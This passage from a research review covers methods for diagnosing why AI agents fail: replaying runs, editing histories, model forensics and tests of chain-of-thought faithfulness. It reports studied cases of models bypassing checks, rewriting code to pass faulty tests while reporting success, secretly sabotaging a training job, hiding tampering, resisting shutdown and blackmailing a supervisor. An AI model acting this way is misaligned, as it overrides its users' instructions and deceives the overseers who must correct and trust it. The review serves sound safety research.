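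A repair can succeed at a step other than the decisive one, because a later action can sometimes undo the damage. A model that is good at repairing finished runs may still be poor at preventing failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairs but the weakest of five models at intervening during a run.

### Failures that build up gradually

Some failures have no single decisive step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how a coding agent's chance of success changed during 47 failed runs. They restored the agent's files and message history at many points in each run and let it continue with fresh random choices, using an average of 331 continuations per run. The share that succeeded is the value of that point:

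V(t) = P(success | the first t steps, with the remaining step budget)

The value V(t) starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The drop at each step, V(t − 1) − V(t), is that step's share of the loss. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

A single drop accounted for at least half of the loss in 17 of the 47 runs, while the loss was more spread out in the other 30. Even 331 continuations are often too few to identify the largest drop. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it chose exactly the right step only 28% of the time. In all 47 runs, they could establish a point of no return, after which they were 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%.

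They also had four OpenAI models read the logs and mark the first mistake. The models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of the 188 answers. The researchers measured the drop directly at 95 of the marked steps and found none at 64 of them. Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

Despite these results, the marked steps may still have been mistakes. The drop measures how much worse an action is than what the agent usually does at that point. If the agent nearly always misreads a certain instruction, its chance of success is already low before the misreading and hardly falls afterwards. Correcting the misreading could still rescue the run.

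However, the labels were a poor guide to when to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at points chosen from the measured values would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the points the models labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. When they actually restarted the agent in 30 of the runs, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued without a restart.

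### Checking that a replay is faithful

An analyst who restores a run must check that it matches the original. Shen and colleagues compared every restored step with the recording and had to discard about a quarter of the runs they tried, because programs in them printed values that changed between executions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that comparing restored copies with one another is not enough. They used a benchmark whose tools fail at random, saved 24 states as snapshots, and restored each one five times. A fixed script chose the actions, so a language model could not have caused any differences. The table shows how many of the 24 states produced a difference.

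| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| The same, with the random stream's position also restored | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots were identical, but they did not record how many random numbers the program had already used. The live run continued from the middle of its stream of random numbers, while every restored copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore all had the same tool failures, but these often differed from the failures in the live run. Chatzi and colleagues avoided this problem in their rewritten stories by saving the random number generator's state at every word.

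The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried each failed tool call. An analyst who checked only the outcome would have wrongly concluded that the replay was perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the imperfections in the replay change what a language-model agent does.

They found another problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. Their program restored the database files, but the environment kept using the copies in its memory and gave no error message.

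### Four ways to alter a history, and a reporting standard

Once the replay is reliable, the analyst can test whether something in the agent's history caused its behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change what the agent sees while leaving its environment as it was:

- **Heal the history.** The analyst repairs earlier errors, or replaces the history with a correct one.
- **Change the source.** The words stay identical but appear to come from someone else. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that they cite, models corrected a wrong claim much more often, by 23 to 93 points, when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory rather than from their own reasoning.
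- **Substitute a placebo.** The analyst inserts neutral or idealised text of the same length. They cite Liu and colleagues, who replaced most of the record of a repeated social dilemma with invented cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.
- **Inject an error.** The analyst adds a mistake, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

These changes measure the effect of what the agent reads, but not of any damage it has done. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, it would read in a healed history that the file still exists, and its next action might fail because the file is gone. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the analyst has to restart the run from before it happened.

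Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Anyone making such a claim should remove, replace or re-attribute the suspected cause and rerun the agent from a restored state, or use an estimation method that others have validated against such experiments. They should also report how closely an unaltered replay matches the live run. None of the earlier methods the researchers reviewed reported this figure, and they acknowledge that their own measurements, including the ActBench analysis, do not apply the standard.

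How closely a replay must match the original depends on the claim. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run requires an exact replay. A claim about behaviour rates requires only that repeated replays and repeated live runs give similar results, within a margin the analyst sets beforehand. Exact replay may be impossible with a model on a company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls.

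## Did it mean to do it, or was it confused?

An analyst who has found the step that caused a failure may still not know whether the agent understood what it was doing. Suppose a company catches a coding agent deleting the program that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such incidents, explains that the protection the company needs depends on why the agent did it. If the agent was only trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. An agent that was trying to escape oversight would find a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

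*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls a harmful action misalignment if the agent knew it went against the user's intent and did it anyway, and a mistake if the agent did not realise it was causing harm. It is often hard to tell which happened. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helps a founder close down a company whose files list a $35,000 payment to the founder. GPT-5.5 read the files, then drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left the payment out, and later replaced the entry with a vaguer one when the founder asked. It never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it saw that the founder's figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the first run.

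### Many goals, one policy

This difficulty can be stated exactly in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many goals fit the same behaviour, even assuming the agent acts perfectly. For example, a goal that rewards every outcome equally fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

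Real agents also make mistakes, so the analyst has to work out how competent the agent is as well as what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), write the policy as

π = p(R)

where R is the agent's goal, expressed as a reward function, and p is a "planner" that turns a goal into a policy, including any errors the agent makes along the way. For an agent that always walks to the pill in the maze, at least three pairs of R and p fit:

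| Goal (R) | How the agent acts on its goal (p) |
|---|---|
| Reach the pill | Always picks the best action |
| Avoid the pill | Always picks the worst action |
| None | Walks to the pill whatever its goal is |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an analyst cannot reject the last two pairs, silly as they look, by preferring the simplest explanation. Any pair that produces the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two add almost nothing to the policy ("do this, and want nothing"), so they are about as simple as a pair can be.

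All three pairs predict the same behaviour, both in the logged runs and in every possible experiment. An analyst therefore has to add an assumption, such as that if an agent can explain a rule when asked, it also understands the rule while working. With that assumption, confusion and intent predict different behaviour, so experiments can help to tell them apart.

### Reading the reasoning, then changing the situation

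*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, sets out a two-step method for such investigations, which the post calls model forensics. The analyst first reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers or acts, and collects hypotheses about why it acted as it did. The chain of thought may be inaccurate, so the analyst then tests the hypotheses by changing the prompt or the environment and running the agent again. The researchers have no known correct answer to check against, so they look for independent experiments that support the same conclusion. They practised on six environments in which models do something concerning.

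The first step matters because the true reason may be one a person would not think of. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results after Anthropic's testers inserted false, defamatory material about the company. Closer inspection of this apparent deception showed that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in what an agent reads), which it had been trained to ignore.

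The post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a harmless explanation. The cases were chosen to show that this happens, so we can't tell from them how often it does. Some of the explanations are also less certain than others. In one case, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 better at maths in general, but it often built the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that Kimi had shown poor judgement rather than cheated on purpose. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on it every turn.

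### Avoiding a lot of work

The researchers investigated another of Kimi K2 Thinking's habits more thoroughly. They asked it to set up a type checker, a program that finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data, to run before every commit (a saved change to the code). Kimi then had to add a small marker file and commit it. The code already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. In its chain of thought, it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and it gave justifications, such as claiming that its approach was more proper than the user's.

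If Kimi was avoiding work, it should go around the check less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it had instead misunderstood the task and concluded that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

Reducing the number of errors may also make the task easier, so the first result would fit an agent that gives up when a task is too hard for it. An analyst could separate effort from difficulty by comparing many trivial errors with a few hard ones. The second result makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, provided Kimi understands the situation as well while working as it does when asked about it.

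The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. An agent that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing all the errors. The researchers concluded that Kimi does avoid effort, but they found no substantial evidence that it thought it was acting against the user's wishes.

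### Why finding no cover-up is weak evidence

They also warn that this second conclusion could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test, failed to understand what the choice of review would do, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

How much the result should reassure an analyst depends on how likely a guilty agent would be to reveal itself in the test. Call that probability h, and suppose that an innocent agent never appears to be hiding anything. If the analyst starts at 50%, then after a test that finds no cover-up,

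P(agent knew | no cover-up) = (1 − h) / (2 − h)

The probability falls to 9% if h is 0.9, but only to 44% if h is 0.2. More runs may not help, because the cover-up may be missing from all of them for the same reason. For example, if Kimi never realised that a narrow review would hide the workaround, a thousand runs would be no more informative than one.

To estimate h, the analyst needs an agent that is known to be guilty, such as the Gemini models to which Krakovna and colleagues gave a hidden goal. The post proposes a harder check, in which two agents do the same harmful thing for different reasons. The user owes a friend money, and both agents send money to an email address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The first agent has instructions to send money to the false address. The second was repaying the friend, and the researchers then edited its records to replace the real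 address with the false one everywhere. A good investigation should find that only the first agent is guilty.

Analysts who look for concealment can also miss agents that break rules openly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents programming tasks that included a test contradicting the specification. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution so the faulty test would pass. In 70 of those runs, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, so it knew about the conflict.

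Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs and never explained the conflict. In one task, it wrote a correct search algorithm, then added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the faulty test, and reported that all tests had passed. The model could hardly have written that line without noticing that the correct algorithm failed the test, so its failure to explain the conflict is poor evidence that it was unaware of the problem.

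Finding concealment is usually more informative than not finding it. Lynch and colleagues placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it had to intervene subtly. It replaced a data file with zeros so that the training would have no effect, reported that the job had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Gemini made hidden changes in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in one of 20 runs.

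Confusion about what the team wanted can't explain reasoning like this. Gemini might still have been role-playing in what it took to be fiction, since it mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 20 runs. The researchers also searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rate of 11 in 20 is weak evidence of how often Gemini would do this in ordinary work.

### An email with several reasons behind it

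An agent can also have more than one reason for an action. In their funding-email scenario, Aditya and Gerson tried to find out why Kimi K2.5 often told investors about the company's surveillance client. They changed one part of the scenario at a time, then several together.

| Change to the scenario | Runs in which Kimi disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| An unremarkable document replaces the one about surveillance | 0% |
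| The client monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The document includes an assessment that everything is legal | 56% |
| The document says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Kimi is not told that it is working in an automated process | 51% |
| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of the main factors are removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical problem had by far the largest effect of any change that kept some form of surveillance. But a document about monitoring vehicles may also seem less legally risky and less likely to embarrass investors, so the 30-point drop may not come from ethics alone. Aditya and Gerson describe this as a general problem with their method, because it is often unclear what else an edit has changed.

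The country seemed to make little difference when tested alone. But after several other reasons to disclose were removed, including signs that the company had misrepresented its client, moving the company to Sweden reduced disclosure from 19% to 3%. Changing one factor at a time would not have revealed this effect, just as correcting one error at a time would not have revealed both causes of the wrong refund.

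They also changed who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the board in 88% of runs, to new investors in 65%, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. If Kimi had mainly wanted to expose wrongdoing, it should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. Instead, it was more likely to disclose when the recipient had money at stake. The two sets of results are compatible, because the surveillance may give Kimi something to warn about, and the recipient's stake may determine whether it gives the warning.

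Another of their cases had a single dominant factor. DeepSeek R1 had to complete a maths test and then say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It found a note in a file from an earlier copy of itself, which had made the questions easier so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 said it had noticed nothing suspicious.

R1 might have failed to report the tampering because it thought the question did not cover the note. To check, the researchers changed the note to say that the earlier copy of R1 had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then failed to report it in only 1 of 86 runs, so it did understand the question. When the note said that a developer, rather than an earlier copy of R1, had tampered with the test to prevent military use, R1's rate of failing to report fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. The same change at most halved the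 rate in the other models tested. R1's chain of thought often included the argument that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should act consistently with it. An analyst who had considered only ethics and confusion would have missed this motive.

### The dispute over shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the best-known dispute of this kind. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate dropped to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

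In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda recreated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was the request that would trigger the shutdown, which is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

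| Situation | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| They tell Gemini to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| They say that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but Gemini will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after Gemini has finished the task | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply with the instruction to allow a shutdown, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive.

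The clearest instructions also told the model to keep requesting problems, so they changed two things at once. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had added this after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clarifying how to comply. Full compliance also doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that the instruction outweighed. The researchers allow for a mild preference and say that the environment is too noisy to measure it.

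Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which did not completely remove the resistance. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than the ones it had written. A small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's. It also notes that models in Palisade's tests resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when the user gave it. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, so unclear priorities alone do not easily explain this result.

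The two teams agree more than the word "dispute" implies, since neither explanation requires the models to want to survive. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a later account of the work, says the models resist in order to keep pursuing their goals, and suggests this is because training makes them "go hard" at tasks. The remaining disagreement is about how worrying the result is.

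A reader replied to Google DeepMind that staying switched on is useful for almost any task, and that an agent that works this out is reasoning exactly as safety researchers fear. Developers can forbid one such behaviour in a prompt, but they can't list them all. One of the researchers answered that the source of the goal matters. If the agent takes its goal from the prompt, developers can add a general rule to the prompt that overrides that goal. They couldn't rely on such a rule if the agent carried its own goal from one situation to the next. The reader thought this distinction less important, because an agent that works out anew in each task that staying on is useful would be dangerous too.

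Another reader doubted that the original instruction was ambiguous, arguing that a student told to let someone take their pen during a quiz would not hide the pen. The researchers instead compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game, and the player wonders whether the announcement is part of the puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini did not comply despite the instruction to allow a shutdown, it raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the challenge.

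Thorstad argues that the findings are some evidence that models sometimes resist shutdown, but weak evidence that they would do so when catastrophe was at stake. The study used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern once they had clear instructions.

### One sentence in the blackmail test

The same question arose over blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports a test in which a model reads fictional emails showing that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Several of the 16 models tested threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

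The prompt in such tests told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction was evidently a major cause of the behaviour, but it is less clear why. It might have suggested to the model what the scenario called for, or brought out a wish to survive that the model already had. The post also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that the sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. That counts against the second explanation, though 18% is still a high rate for a model that was not told to think about its own future.

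*From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios under five sets of instructions. It concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially reduced the problem in newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Gerson and Aditya warn in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that test environments can be contrived in many ways. They recommend that the prompt not push the agent towards the behaviour, that the agent have an acceptable alternative, and that the user's wishes be clear. The blackmail test did poorly on the first two. The type-checking task did better on all three, because nothing in the prompt encouraged a workaround and Kimi could have fixed the errors.

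### Washoe, Nim and the critics

Some researchers think the whole field attributes intentions too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers took such anecdotes as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. He found that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

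Summerfield and colleagues criticise work on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, leaving its theory unclear, and using language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. A researcher suggested the website TaskRabbit and operated the browser in a test that is widely retold as GPT-4 deciding to hire a worker there and deceiving them into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and these could have just been bad moves.

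They also suggest a control for shutdown experiments, in which researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A while giving it information that dessert B is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as it does between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, the shutdown result may show only how models handle conflicting instructions. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of what the actor would do off stage.

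Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *Position* that the same behaviour can come from an unclear instruction, role-play, a habit learned from reward (such as finishing every task), or a real goal. They ask researchers to match their evidence to their claims, so a claim about why a model did something has to meet a higher standard than a claim about what it did. They use the shutdown study as an example of missing controls, but describe it as a study of self-preservation, which is not how Palisade presents it.

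Neither group denies that models could scheme. Their criticisms apply less to the newer studies, which report how often a behaviour occurs and compare conditions designed to distinguish between explanations. Palisade itself now says that most behavioural research proves only that a model *can* do something under certain conditions. The objection to mentalistic language is harder to answer with more runs, because calling a model "lazy" seems to imply more than any number of workarounds could show.

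### Motives as predictions

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* answers this objection by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. It credits Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, with most of the thinking on this point. In this sense, "Kimi avoids effort" means that Kimi takes more shortcuts as the work increases, in type checking and elsewhere. It doesn't imply that Kimi feels reluctant. The claim would be wrong if Kimi's shortcuts on other tasks did not depend on the amount of work.

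With this definition, analysts can investigate motives that no single run would reveal. The post gives the example of agents that make their work look more successful than it is. They could do this out of dishonesty or lack of skill, so an analyst could measure whether they do it more when the task is harder, when nobody is checking, or when they have something to gain. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles, and instructions did little to stop this, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. By the post's reasoning, the model would be more worrying if it had kept cheating.

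The definition assumes that some simple factor exists. But a model may have one internal process that drives an action and another that represents the action as wrong, in which case there may be no single answer to whether "it" knew.

Defining motives this way makes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described less important for many decisions, though it does not remove it. Pairs of goals and planners that produce the same policy lead to the same predictions, so the company whose agent deleted the monitoring program can decide whether a filter is enough without choosing between them. It can restore the run, add the filter, and see what the agent does when its command fails. An agent that wants faster software should look for savings elsewhere, while one that wants to avoid oversight should look for another way to disable the monitor. An agent that does neither may not want to avoid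 oversight, or it may have realised that someone was watching.

Which pair of goal and judgement an agent has also matters if developers change the agent. Improving its planning should make it safer if it has a good goal and poor judgement, but more dangerous if it has a bad goal, even if its behaviour before the change would have been identical in both cases.

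## Can the agent's own explanation, or a reading of its activations, replace an experiment?

Experiments require many runs and a way to restart the agent. It would be much easier to ask the agent why it acted, read its chain of thought, or look for the reason in its activations.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model's explanation left out a major influence on its choice. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the beginning of the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and the only reason it gave was that the show had been a big hit. When the show was at the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

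An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that led to the behaviour. An unfaithful explanation isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may be wrong about what caused its behaviour. It can also be plausible, so an analyst can't judge faithfulness by how sensible an explanation sounds.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness is itself a small experiment. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought.

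*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when hints influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, so an analyst who reads only the answer will miss most of them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found that this concealment depended on the type of hint. Models were more open about following someone's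 opinion than about following a hint based on unethical information.

These rates also depend on the marking method. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 influenced answers, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on opinions, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

A model may also switch answers by chance. Each model in Young's study answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Suppose a hint causes 25 switches and 5 more happen by chance. A perfectly faithful model would then mention the hint as a reason in only 25 of 30 cases, or 83%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives such randomness as one reason why existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves. Repeating each version of the question would solve the problem but require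 more runs.

A model that usually acknowledges one kind of hint may not acknowledge another. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Removing a sentence from the reasoning

A model may mention a factor that had no influence, so analysts also need to know which parts of its reasoning affected the outcome. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures this by resampling, much as Shah redraws the steps of a run. The analyst has the model rewrite its reasoning from some sentence onwards many times, and keeps the versions in which the new sentence has a different meaning. The sentence's importance is

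importance = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, for instance by backtracking, mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

However, a model may restate the same idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea is gone from the rest of the reasoning, and count the attempts this takes. They applied the method to four open models in the blackmail test, using 20 chains of thought from each, all of which had ended in blackmail.

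Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them changed the outcome by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time, this would be a change of about two to four percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

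Macar and colleagues removed the sentences about survival and concluded that the models wrote them more as justifications than as reasons. The experiment is good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because the threat of shutdown was still in the prompt and a model could respond to it without writing about survival. Testing the motive would require changing the threat.

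The source of a replacement sentence also matters. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the blackmail rate barely changed. The rate fell much more, in some cases to zero, when they inserted sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point. An analyst who tried only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that doubt has no effect.

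Resampling can also show how a hint influences a model's answer when the model doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint had evidently biased many small decisions, so no single sentence would have revealed its influence. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often signals a second thought, 30% less often with a hint.

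In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell which steps in a model's reasoning matter. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. The first time, this did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but well below the best performance possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

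The same idea applies to what an agent has read. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove sentences from an agent's history and measure how much less probable its action becomes. In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to the agent's memory of earlier refunds that earned high ratings. The researchers tested the method on only eight cases, which they constructed themselves.

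### Do explanations help someone predict the agent?

A hint test only shows whether a model reports the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it also stops working when hints no longer influence models' answers. They propose a broader test of faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

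In their experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

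The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Even perfect explanations would not reach 100%, because a model that answers at random can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, out of an estimated maximum of 77.8%.

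Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the five families tested, another model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own. Most of the gain therefore does not require a model's knowledge of itself, though the rest may come from it.

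In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

These are averages over simple yes-or-no decisions, mostly about people described by a short list of features. The models also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. An analyst can reasonably use an explanation to improve a forecast, but would need other evidence before relying on it when the agent might have a reason to mislead.

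### An automated investigator

Real behaviour is messier than a planted hint or a table of patients. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and test its causes. It works as follows:

1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
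3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. The model writes 30 responses to each version, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanations usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

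| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| max and min become a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only max changes, to a | about 17% |
| Only min changes, to offset | about 7% |
| max and min become upper and lower | about 57% |
| The surrounding code is removed | about 93% |
| A comment explains what the two numbers do | about 73% |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | about 43% |

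The names evidently misled Gemma, mostly when both suggested the limits of a range. The surrounding code made no clear difference. The investigator also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, although asking it to look for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates to judge other methods.

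### Reading activations instead

They turned the experiments into claims such as "renaming these parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 points". A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations:

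- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, each of which has a label.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim as more likely than a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

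| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

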